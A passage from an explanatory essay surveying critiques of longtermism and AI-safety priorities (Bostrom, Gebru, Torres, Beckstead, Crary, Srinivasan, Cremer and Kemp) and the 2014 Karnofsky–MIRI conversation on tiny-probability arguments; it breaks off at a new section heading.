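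### Whose interests, and whose decision

Living people would not all choose the same launch date. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will and has more to lose if the launch fails. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain.

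Readers on LessWrong objected that counting years of life leaves out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait. Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, which might have ended humanity long ago. Bostrom said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics, but he thinks it may be part of a better view and that working out its implications separately is useful. In the paper, he warns that a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret or military programmes or become permanent, but he doesn't recommend any particular policy there.

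The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this disclaimer too convenient. In *Full speed ahead!*, he criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, but he also objects on behalf of people alive today. He guesses, without citing a survey, that most of them would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which no calculation of life expectancy can provide.

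## The charge that the arithmetic devalues present victims

Häggström wanted most living people to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. AI ethics scholars also defend the interests of living people, but mainly those whom AI systems already harm. They object that once the calculation includes possible future lives, nothing that happens to these people can change the result.

Suppose an AI system harms 10 million people. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates, those people are one ten-millionth of the total. Even if the harm killed them all, a total utilitarian would value preventing it no more than lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten million. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by a hundred times that amount. By this calculation, a donor who was certain to save all 10 million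 people with $1 billion should give the money to AI safety instead.

Greaves and MacAskill consider 10²⁴ lives a reasonable minimum. On that figure, the same $1 billion is worth 10¹⁹ lives, over a billion times the world's population. No harm to living people could then matter as much, unless it also changed the long-term future.

### The people the critics mean

In their DAIR statement of March 2023, the Stochastic Parrots researchers named some of these people, including immigrants who face "digital border walls", artists whose work companies take for profit, gig workers who struggle to pay their bills, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems.

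Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit, is one of the best-known victims of a false face match. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Face-recognition software had matched his driving-licence photo to a blurry image of a man stealing watches from a shop. Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and in 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based on a face match alone.

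In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had hired a contractor, Sama, whose employees in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture to train a filter to recognise them. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. That July Mophat Okinyi and three other former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions and to regulate the outsourcing of such work.

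Williams's arrest counts for little in the sum. If only the lost time counts, 30 hours is about one 23,000th of an 80-year life. By Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure, $100 given to AI safety does as much good as saving a hundred lives, so it outweighs more than two million such arrests. The fear and humiliation add to the harm, but even if they made each arrest count a thousand times as much, the $100 would still outweigh two thousand arrests.

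### Gebru's article and the 2023 statement

Gebru's WIRED article of November 2022 focuses more on what wealthy people did with the conclusion of this arithmetic than on the arithmetic itself. She begins with effective altruists who decided that preventing an AI apocalypse was the world's most pressing problem, and with 80,000 Hours, which put AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its recommended careers. Billionaires then paid for institutes, university courses and companies with the same goal. Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others committed $1 billion to OpenAI when it started in 2015. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI executives, raised $704 million, most of it from donors whom Gebru links to effective altruism.

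According to Gebru, this money helped cause the harm that safety research was supposed to prevent. OpenAI's release of GPT-3, an early large language model, set off a race to build bigger ones, which produced large amounts of hateful text and disinformation. Companies also dropped precautions to keep up with each other. OpenAI, for example, lifted its restriction on sharing realistic computer-generated faces after new companies such as Stability AI called such measures "paternalistic". Gebru contrasts these companies with Te Hiku Media, which built language technology for te reo Māori and licenses the data so that Māori people benefit from it first.

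Gebru's evidence is strongest on who funded what and weaker on whether the fear of extinction caused the race. Her examples include products from Meta and Stability AI, but she doesn't connect either company's decisions to effective altruism. Companies can race for profit without any view about the far future, and the 2023 statement, which Gebru co-wrote, attributes the race to the profit motive.

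That statement lists three kinds of ongoing harm that the letter calling for a pause didn't address:

- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few.
- Synthetic media reproduce oppression and make it harder for people to know what is true.
- A small number of people are gaining more power, which makes social inequality worse.

The researchers also objected to language in the letter such as "powerful digital minds", which they said encourages people to trust chatbots too much and to hold the software responsible for what its makers did. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and making them accountable for what their products generate. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology executives shouldn't make the decisions, but they didn't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money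 to make them either. They thought the people most affected should have a say.

The letter's argument doesn't require counting future lives. The text that Daily Nous reprinted asks whether people should automate all jobs, including fulfilling ones, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Someone could ask both questions solely for the sake of people alive today. The statement's objection that the letter overlooked people such as Okinyi is therefore stronger than its claim that the letter's concerns come from longtermism. Many of the letter's signatories may have had no opinion about the far future.

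### Torres's essays

Émile Torres, who once published a book defending the general idea of longtermism, makes the argument about numbers most directly. In the Aeon essay *Against longtermism*, Torres calls longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

Torres had set out much of the case in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). One example is a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of the 10²³ people who could live in the Virgo Supercluster. That percentage is 10 billion people, so a longtermist who compares only the number of people who benefit would leave the billion in poverty. The example assumes that both benefits are certain, which makes the choice easier than any real one.

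Torres's next example includes the probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if 10¹⁴ people are yet to live, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres imagines the two philosophers in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that lowers the risk of extinction by this amount. On their view the options are equally good, so they would have to toss a coin. The second button also makes it less likely that everyone now alive dies, but with eight billion people alive, that saves only about 80 of them in expectation. Nearly all of its value comes from future people, who may never exist.

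Torres applies the same reasoning to climate change. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in 1,000 from climate change and one in ten from AI. Torres argues that longtermists therefore give a low priority to a disaster that may displace 18 million people in Bangladesh by 2050 and destroy the homeland of Maldivians. Longtermists reply that they use "existential" to classify disasters, not to excuse the rest, just as calling one crime a genocide and another a murder doesn't make the murder acceptable. This answers the accusation that they don't care about climate change but not the complaint about priorities, because a donor who follows Ord's estimates will still usually give to AI safety first.

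Torres also claims that longtermism appeals to the very rich because it excuses them from worrying about poverty and implies that they are better people for worrying about something else. That would help explain why the view spread, and it is a good reason to examine it carefully, but it would not show that longtermism is false.

Torres also fears that people who think the whole future depends on them will use extraordinary means against anyone in their way. The essay's evidence is Torres's report that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists after Torres published a short critique. This is evidence of intolerance rather than violence. The worry about harmful means also has less force against Greaves and MacAskill, who allow for moral constraints.

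In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) defends an "equivalence view", on which extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On this view, a superintelligence that killed everyone would cause the worst catastrophe possible, because it would kill the most people, although Torres doubts the arguments that this will happen. If everyone freely chose not to have children, humanity would end but nothing bad would have happened. Torres objects to total utilitarians who treat people as "containers" of value and so regard an empty universe as a terrible waste of space.

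### Bostrom's ripples

Critics often quote a sentence from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) about disasters that humanity has survived, including both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS. Bostrom calls them tragic for the people immediately affected, but writes that "from the perspective of humankind as a whole" even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". His reason is that they have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness or determined the long-term fate of the species.

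Bostrom was explaining that humanity is badly prepared for extinction because people learn to deal with dangers by surviving them, and a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from it. Earlier in the paper, he warns that calling a disaster "endurable" doesn't mean it is acceptable or "not very serious". His example is a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, which would be endurable but extremely horrible. He adds that such events could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups.

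These qualifications answer the charge that Bostrom thought the Holocaust didn't matter, but they don't fully support his sentence about suffering. The Second World War killed roughly one in forty of the people alive when it began, which is a small change in total suffering only if the total covers a very long history. In a later, shorter version of the passage, Bostrom kept the comparison to ripples and the point about humanity's long-term fate, but not the claim about the amount of suffering.

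Torres quotes a similar remark from Bostrom's later work, which called a collapse of global civilisation from which humanity could recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, Bostrom suggested that people should perhaps regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Torres also quotes Bostrom's instruction to make existential risk priority "number one, two, three, and four", but omits the opening words, which limit it to standard utilitarians.

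Even with Bostrom's qualifications, his categories make some atrocities a lower priority for anyone who puts existential risk first. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, points out that the enslavement of vast numbers of people doesn't count as existential, because the rest of humanity survives with its potential intact. Bostrom himself cites the annihilation of several Native American nations as an example of a merely local disaster.

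In *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Haydn Belfield concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but he thinks newer accounts, especially Ord's book *The Precipice*, avoid them.

### Beckstead's comparison of rich and poor countries

The other disputed passage is one paragraph in Beckstead's dissertation of almost 200 pages, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead writes that by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving a life in a poor country is about as important as saving one in a rich country. But he argues that saving a life in a rich country may have larger "ripple effects" on later generations, because richer countries innovate more and have more productive workers. It therefore seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", other things being equal.

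Torres argues that this supports white supremacy, as the scholar Frances Lee Ansley defines the term. Torres also points out that many poor countries are poor partly because richer ones colonised and exploited them. *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* (Kessler 2024) uses Beckstead's paragraph to argue that longtermism assigns much less value to people who live in poverty far from the centres of power. When quoting it, Kessler leaves out the sentence about ordinary humanitarian standards, in which Beckstead begins by treating the two lives as equally important.

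At the start of the dissertation, Beckstead explains that by "important" he means only good or bad consequences for the world in general. He sets aside how shaping the far future compares with other moral considerations, such as special obligations and justice. He had also joined Giving What We Can when it was concerned only with global poverty, and as a student he gave a tenth of his income to charities that help the poor.

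The words "other things being equal" matter because the cost of saving a life varies enormously. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, while the American government will spend $7 million to save one. For a donor facing those two prices, saving a life in the rich country would be the better choice only if it did more than 1,750 times as much good. Productivity alone is unlikely to make such a difference, which helps to explain how Beckstead could write the paragraph and still give to the poor.

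The difference in cost doesn't remove the objection. If a hospital could save either a patient from a rich country or one from a poor country at the same cost, Beckstead's comparison would favour the patient from the rich country. If the poor country is less productive because colonisers plundered it, that injustice becomes a reason to let its patient die. Beckstead's empirical assumption could also be wrong. If inequality makes societies less stable, saving the patient from the poor country might do more good. But her life would then matter more only because of its effects on the future, and critics object to that reasoning whichever patient it favours.

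### Equal weight and unequal numbers

Critics often combine the charge that longtermists value each living person less than each future person with the charge that living people always lose out because future people outnumber them. Utilitarians deny the first charge and accept the second.

A Taipei Times report on the movement (2023) describes longtermists as owing each future person the same duty they owe anyone alive today, and concludes that future people carry much more weight because there are so many of them. This is accurate if "weight" refers to the whole group. Eight billion people are 0.008% of 10¹⁴, but each counts exactly as much as any other person. Kessler's claim that longtermism "radically diminishes" the value of people alive today is true of their share of the total, but not of any individual's value.

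Giving everyone equal weight protects a minority less than it seems to. In an election, members of a small minority can each have one vote and still lose every time, and they may reasonably complain that the rules never protect them. Classic utilitarians can answer this complaint in ordinary cases, because they side with a minority that stands to lose more in total than the majority gains. That answer fails when the majority is thousands of times larger and its members stand to lose their whole lives.

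Beckstead's paragraph raises the further difficulty that utilitarians can truthfully say they value everyone equally and still treat people very unequally when deciding whom to save. Saving a person has value for that person and also affects everyone who comes later. Suppose the value to the person is always 1, but the later effects of saving an engineer in a rich country are worth 5 and those of saving a farmer in a poor one are worth 2. The totals are 6 and 3, so the engineer comes first, although both lives are equally valuable in themselves. The larger the later effects are, the less the value to the person saved matters to the decision.

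### How longtermists answer

Longtermists usually begin by noting that every choice of cause leaves somebody without help. A donor who pays for malaria nets isn't paying Williams's lawyers, and a climate campaigner could face the same complaint from someone who is hungry now. Longtermists don't accept that such choices show contempt for the people left out. They think a donor who can't help everyone should help where she can do the most good.

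Longtermists also argue that critics overlook victims who cannot protest. MacAskill says that the experiences of people born later are no less real, and people already act as if this were true when they mark nuclear waste sites to warn distant generations away. Singer argued that a refugee's distance doesn't weaken her claim to help. Longtermists say the same about distance in time, and believe they are extending concern for powerless people rather than departing from it.

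Greaves and MacAskill have a narrower reply. They do not assume consequentialism, so the equal value of Torres's two buttons doesn't settle whether anyone may leave a million people to die, let alone kill them. This is a good answer to Torres's claim that longtermists would have to sacrifice billions of living people for a tiny reduction in risk.

The appeal to moral constraints is a weaker answer to the complaint about priorities. Greaves and MacAskill write that much of what society prioritises today would change if it adopted their views. They want the calculation to influence where people give money and which careers they choose, and helping one group instead of another usually violates no moral constraint. Present victims could therefore lose the comparison every time without anyone wronging them by Greaves and MacAskill's standards.

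### What victims are owed

The critics answer that this is the wrong comparison because victims have claims of justice, which a particular person holds against whoever wronged her. Suppose an employer withholds $4,000 in wages and gives the money to a bednet charity. By the usual estimate he has saved a life, which is worth far more than what his employee lost. He still owes her the wages, and she doesn't have to show she would have done more good with them.

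The same is true of Williams and Okinyi. Williams asked the city whose police had arrested him to compensate him and to stop its police from doing the same to other people. He didn't ask a philanthropist to choose him over future generations. The 2023 statement makes the same demand in general terms, holding the companies that build AI systems responsible and asking for rules that protect people's rights. Doing a greater good for someone else doesn't settle a debt to one person, so it is beside the point that $100 supposedly outweighs two million arrests.

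A strict total utilitarian has to reject this reasoning, because she thinks paying a debt matters only for its effects, such as people's trust that others will keep their word. But most longtermists can accept the reasoning. Greaves and MacAskill's principle applies only to options that violate no serious moral constraint, and Beckstead left questions of justice open. Someone can consistently believe that preventing extinction is the best use of a charitable donation and that OpenAI should make sure its contractors' workers earn a decent wage.

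The appeal to justice also has a limit. It applies to what the Detroit police and OpenAI owe, but a donor who has wronged neither Williams nor Okinyi doesn't owe them compensation. She may have a duty to help, but she has to decide whom to help first, and the number of people at stake may still matter. Gebru's account of the money is therefore important to the argument, because if donors who feared extinction helped to build the companies that did the harm, some of them share responsibility for it and may owe part of what they give as compensation.

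Longtermists can point out that people who don't exist yet may also have claims of justice one day. Many of the people in Bangladesh who will lose their homes to rising seas haven't been born, and Torres is right to count them. They will be able to say that earlier generations wronged them. Nobody could make that complaint about never having been born, so an appeal to justice supports protecting future people from harm much more clearly than it supports making sure they exist.

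## The objection to the impartial standpoint and to who does the counting

Someone who accepts that debts of justice come first can still rank the rest of her choices by how much good they do. Many scholars reject this ranking even for a donor who owes nobody anything. They object to the detached standpoint from which she compares lives, and would do so even if the comparison favoured the people they care about.

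### A person's own life and the point of view of the universe

Sidgwick called the utilitarian standpoint "the point of view of the universe", from which a person's own friends and projects count no more than anybody else's. In the 1970s and 1980s the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that this standpoint threatens people's integrity, because they can take it only by stepping back from the relationships and activities they value most. On one reading of Williams, a utilitarian can never fully commit to a person or a principle, because she has to be ready to abandon either as soon as something else would do more good.

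Singer faced such a choice when his mother developed Alzheimer's disease. He paid for her care, and told an interviewer in 1999 that this was "probably not the best use you could make of my money". *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a philosopher's assessment of a book of essays against effective altruism, estimates that five years of such care would cost about £200,000, at the British average of £800 a week. By effective altruists' estimates, that money would prevent the deaths of fifty children. Many people could accept putting fifty lives before a parent's comfort in a rare emergency, but the reviewer points out that wealthy people face this choice repeatedly, because the world is so unequal and some life-saving treatments are so cheap.

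Effective altruists often allow people to spend some time and money on those they love, as long as they do enough good elsewhere. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan rejects that condition in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. She imagines someone who could either console a bereaved friend for a few hours or spend the time earning money for charity. Srinivasan thinks the person should stay because the friend is in distress, and that it doesn't matter whether the person has done enough good elsewhere.

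Srinivasan makes the same point about careers. MacAskill once argued that a banker who gives away his salary needn't worry about the harm his job does, since somebody else would otherwise take the job. He compared such a banker to Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis and saved 1,200 Jews. MacAskill later stopped recommending jobs that he thinks cause direct harm, partly because an extra banker may well increase the number of bankers. Srinivasan thinks that what people do with their own lives matters, as well as the consequences, so her objection applies whether or not the number of bankers increases.

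### What a detached observer misses

Some effective altruists reply that Williams wants people to protect their integrity even when that means doing the wrong thing, and that this is self-indulgent. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, thinks this reply overlooks a more serious charge. She argues that a detached observer cannot recognise what matters morally.

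Crary builds on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who worked in Oxford during and after the Second World War. Their work allowed for the idea that values are real features of the world that only people with the right sensitivities can see. For example, anyone with a clock can measure the 30 hours that the Detroit man lost when police arrested him after a false face match. But to see that the police humiliated him in front of his daughters, an observer has to understand what fathers and daughters are to each other, which is impossible for someone who has set all such attachments aside. Crary thinks that people who try to judge without a point of view end up reading into the situation whatever morality they already favour.

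Crary also denies that it makes sense to speak of doing "the most good". Foot held that concern for other people's well-being is one aim within morality, not an outside standard for judging everything else. Giving people what they are owed is another aim, and the two can conflict. Suppose a judge could calm a frightened town by convicting an innocent man. A utilitarian who wants him to refuse has to find a benefit that outweighs the town's distress. On Crary's view, if justice requires the judge to refuse, refusing produces the morally best result, and there is no separate total by which it could be worse.

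In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) extends her criticism to the far future. Kessler quotes her complaint that longtermists treat the deaths and displacement that climate change already causes as "relatively morally insignificant". Future people also raise a difficulty for her own view, because nobody can be sensitive to the circumstances of someone who may live in a million years. A critic can conclude from this that calculations about such people have lost touch with morality, but a longtermist can reply that only abstract reasoning will ever protect them.

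The review defends effective altruists against the accusation of coldness. In the reviewer's experience, they feel more dismay than most people at the suffering of strangers, and no less at the suffering of those they love. They take a "view from everywhere", and they calculate because they can't help everyone. They don't have to be strictly impartial either. Someone who counts a relative ten times as much as a stranger should still save fifty strangers rather than one relative. Similarly, if a future stranger counts for only a millionth as much as a relative, 10¹⁴ of them still count for as much as 100 million relatives, so moderate favouritism doesn't escape the astronomical-stakes argument. Crary's objection is more radical, because she rejects adding people up with any weights at all.

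Crary's account explains what people should notice but gives them no method for choosing when resources run out. A nurse with one bed and two patients may understand each patient's situation perfectly and still not know which to admit. The account also depends on a philosophical view that many other philosophers reject. Crary argues that their preference for abstract reasoning is open to dispute, and she may be right, but that doesn't show that it is mistaken.

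A more practical criticism, which the reviewer accepts, is that effective altruists put great effort into measuring years of healthy life and much less into asking people what they want. One exception is GiveDirectly, a charity that GiveWell long recommended, which gives poor families cash to spend as they like.

### Calculating at the margin

MacAskill advises people to compare what will happen if they act with what will happen if they don't. In his example, as Srinivasan describes it, a doctor in a poor country saves the equivalent of 300 lives over a 40-year career, but another doctor would have saved most of them if she hadn't taken the job. A financier who gives $50,000 a year to a bednet charity for 40 years saves about 580 people who would otherwise have died, so finance seems the better choice.

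The comparison assumes that everyone else carries on as before. This may be reasonable for one graduate, but neither career changes why some countries have too few doctors. Srinivasan complains that MacAskill's book contains almost nothing about debt, war, the exploitation of labour or the other sources of the misery he wants to relieve. She thinks that effective altruism leaves the world's institutions as they are, and that this helps explain why people who benefit from those institutions find it attractive.

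Crary and others call the underlying problem "measurability bias". Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities by effective altruist principles. In 2019 it gave its two highest ratings to nine organisations, at least eight of which focused on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two aimed to change the system itself. The evaluators said they were more confident in their estimates of short-term results. Crary accepts that the reforms may reduce many animals' pain, but fears that they will also help the industry survive.

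Crary later edited *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023) with Carol J. Adams and Lori Gruen. Most of its essays are about campaigns for animals, although a closing piece by the editors discusses longtermism. Two contributors, Brenda Sanders and Simone de Lima, describe campaigns for meat substitutes that are unlikely to change what people eat in poor Black and Latino neighbourhoods in the United States, or in Brazil outside the cities, where the substitutes cost too much and few shops sell them. Local activists know this without running a trial. The reviewer thinks such knowledge is valuable but no replacement for evidence, since the causes of social problems are often hard to see, even for the people who suffer from them.

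The political philosopher Brian Berkey answered the institutional objection in 2018. As Crary reports, he and other defenders accept that some effective altruists have relied too much on the kind of evidence randomised trials provide. But they say the method, properly understood, applies to anything with relevant consequences, including collective efforts to change institutions. Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of winning a law that saves 100,000 lives. In expectation, it saves 1,000 lives at $1,000 each, making it four times as cost-effective as bednets.

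Srinivasan concedes that effective altruists might in principle even support an anti-capitalist revolution, but she doubts that they can put numbers on it. When MacAskill helped an Oxford student decide whether to enter politics, he started from the fact that about one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become members of Parliament, and he valued her attempt at £8 million. Nobody has such a record for people who want to reorganise society. The harder it is to estimate the results, the more effective altruists have to rely on common sense like everyone else.

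This reply doesn't help anyone who wants to calculate the value of preventing extinction but not the value of political change. As the review notes, longtermists and revolutionaries both recommend small changes in the probability of an enormous benefit, and both could make matters much worse. A donor who is willing to guess that $1 billion would avert 1% of AI catastrophes has no good reason not to guess at the effects of a political movement. The charge of measurability bias therefore applies much more to malaria charities than to AI safety, where some campaigners already want a worldwide ban on the most advanced systems.

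Another problem is that people can assign probabilities only to futures they have thought of. The reviewer suspects that longtermists mostly discuss futures imagined by a few prominent people or taken from science fiction. Liberation movements have long thought about other ways to organise society, and some have built small communities to try them out. Effective altruists could use these ideas and experiments without giving up their method.

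Crary doesn't think any such improvement would be enough. She argues that political movements try to change the norms people live by, so treating their results as the effects of a cause misunderstands what they do. But organisers also have to decide whether a strike or a lawsuit is more likely to work, which seems to require thinking about causes.

### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and Torres published their paper on TESCREAL in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and extropians were an especially optimistic group among them. Singularitarians expect machines smarter than people to transform the world, and modern cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through the universe.

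Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the argument that these ideas descend from Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the decades after Darwin and declined in the 1970s. Its followers wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging people with desirable traits to have children and preventing those they considered unfit from having them. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism links the two, because twentieth-century eugenicists first developed it and, according to Gebru and Torres, all the other ideologies on the list are closely connected to it.

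Their evidence comes from the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funds which organisations, and histories of eugenics. They show that some people belong to several of the groups, naming Sam Altman and Elon Musk as examples. They also quote discriminatory remarks by prominent members, point to support for Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence many critics call scientific racism, and trace the community's interest in IQ back to the first eugenicists. Finally, they find the same belief throughout, that advanced AI will bring either paradise or doom.

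The usual reply is that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. If a superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone, Galton's beliefs don't change that. Effective altruism also grew partly out of Singer's essay on the refugees in Bengal. Singer asked rich people to treat distant strangers' lives as equal to their neighbours', which is close to the opposite of what eugenicists wanted.

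This reply works against the genealogy but not against the evidence about present attitudes. People who think that some groups are less intelligent or less valuable may let that belief affect their estimates of whose lives matter most to the future. That would be a reason to check the estimates especially carefully, though we can't tell from the quotations alone how common such attitudes are among safety researchers.

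Critics also object that the TESCREAL label groups opponents together. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reports that the investor Marc Andreessen for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList". Andreessen wants AI companies to move faster, while Yudkowsky, whose rationalism is the R in the acronym, wants governments to stop them. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's answer that effective altruists and the accelerationists who want to speed AI up have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

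Torres is partly right. Many people on both sides hope that humanity's descendants will one day fill the galaxy, and someone who dislikes that future has reason to oppose both. But a government deciding whether to allow the next system needs to know whether its advisers want to build it or ban it, and the label doesn't distinguish between the two.

The paper also makes an argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. Gebru and Torres say engineers cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has defined what it is for. They want researchers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes instead. A safety researcher could accept this argument and still think effective altruism is entirely benign.

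### Choosing risks for everyone

Unlike much of the criticism so far, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp was at a similar centre in Cambridge. They consider the study of global catastrophes vital but think an unrepresentative minority has defined what counts as one.

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant framework the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. It has shaped how the field defines its central concept, existential catastrophe. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom listed a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as one kind. By that standard, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They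 doubt that most people would agree.

Cremer and Kemp have only indirect evidence of what most people think. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Neither survey sampled the general public, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on its views. They acknowledge that an unpopular theory may be correct, but they object to using one to decide what risks everyone should take when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

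The choice of theory affects policy. Someone who thinks humanity must reach technological maturity will see a permanent halt to AI as a catastrophe, while someone who only wants people to survive may welcome it. Cremer and Kemp criticise Ord for calling AI the largest existential risk and then recommending research on how to build it safely instead of moratoriums or surveys of citizens. They are also alarmed by a paper in which Bostrom considers fitting everyone with cameras and microphones to stop individuals from destroying civilisation. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers they then kept, and they could use the threat of extinction to justify almost any measure.

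Cremer and Kemp propose several changes:

- Researchers should study how likely extinction is separately from the questions of why it would be bad and what kind of future would be good.
- They should state their moral and factual assumptions, and learn from climate science and disaster research how several dangers can combine.
- The field should recruit people with different values, backgrounds and disciplines.
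- Assemblies of ordinary citizens should discuss proposed policies, which should then wait for wider public approval.

They expect democracy to make decisions better as well as fairer, and cite Hong and Page, who found that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a less diverse group of better individual problem-solvers. This finding supports asking more people how likely a catastrophe is. It helps less in deciding which risks are worth taking, where people may disagree because they want different things.

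A longtermist can object that an assembly of living citizens doesn't represent everyone either, because people born later will bear the results of its decisions and have no vote. Cremer and Kemp can answer that philosophers in Oxford have no mandate from future people, and that voters who would themselves die in a catastrophe have a strong reason to prevent one. That self-interest also protects future people against extinction, but it protects them less against harms that begin after today's voters are dead.

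The paper caused a dispute before anyone outside the field read it. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the movement's forum, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish it and whether it would cost them and their institutions funding. She called on the movement to break up its large funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and give members more control over grants. The post drew more than 300 comments, and some forum members thought the movement was unusually open to criticism. After FTX collapsed, *If EA community building could be net negative what follows* expressed surprise at how little people had publicly discussed adopting Cremer's proposals.

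Cremer and Kemp republished the paper almost unchanged in *An Anthology of Global Risk* in 2024. By then, their complaint that the field rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies had become less accurate, because the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter had asked for a pause of this kind. But the institute didn't put its proposal to a citizens' assembly.

### If the numbers were right

If every probability and every estimate of lives were correct, the history of eugenics would be no reason to doubt them, and the complaint about institutions would mostly disappear, since the figures would include the effects of political change. Williams and Crary would still object, because they deny that such figures settle what a person should do, but readers who don't share their view of morality need not agree. Cremer and Kemp's objection requires only that people should have a say in the risks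 others impose on them. A surgeon who knows that an operation will probably help still needs the patient's consent. The objection would therefore stand even if AI companies knew the exact odds, as would Häggström's demand that most people agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

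## How far the arithmetic moved safety researchers

Much of this criticism assumes that safety researchers chose their work because of a calculation about future lives, so refuting the calculation would remove their reason for doing it. But a researcher who expects AI to kill her and her children has reason to do the same work even if she ignores future generations. The limited evidence about people's motives suggests that the calculation mattered a great deal to some early supporters and much less to many who came later.

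### The conversation of January 2014

On 16 January 2014 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, discussed existential risk with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Muehlhauser then directed. They published an edited transcript (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), which is a rare record of how supporters of AI safety argued for their cause in private.

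Karnofsky was tired of being told that existential risk was clearly the most important thing. When he asked why, people asked whether he had read "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's 2003 paper on the value at stake in the future. When he criticised MIRI's strategy, they replied, "yeah, but if there's even a chance…", and that ended the conversation. He called this way of choosing a cause "a little bit absurd". "Astronomical Waste" doesn't address whether other people are already working on a problem, and those who cited it to him often hadn't said anything about AI.

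Yudkowsky told Karnofsky, "I endorse your objection," and suggested a joint statement. He had already asked one of the people Karnofsky had in mind to stop using arguments from low probabilities. He later reported that he had checked the paper and found nothing wrong in it, but he could see why they might all now want a caveat that charities devoted to existential risk aren't necessarily the best way to reduce that risk.

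Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who disagreed about AI, both said that the calculation alone had persuaded some early supporters. Karnofsky was mostly remembering arguments from about 2007 to 2009, and Muehlhauser agreed that the people Karnofsky had argued with were not "random people". Muehlhauser also knew of a LessWrong commenter who had donated to MIRI because of a rough estimate in a 2009 talk, although the speaker no longer considered the estimate robust. These are only a handful of cases, and Karnofsky admitted that he spent much more time with GiveWell's smartest fans than with MIRI's.

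MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, a summary that Karnofsky wrote and two of MIRI's leaders edited, records all three agreeing that multiplying big utilities by small probabilities is "not optimal". The journalist Dylan Matthews later used the problem of tiny probabilities to question donations to MIRI. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* points out that MIRI had rejected such reasoning years earlier.

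### What the calculation did for Yudkowsky

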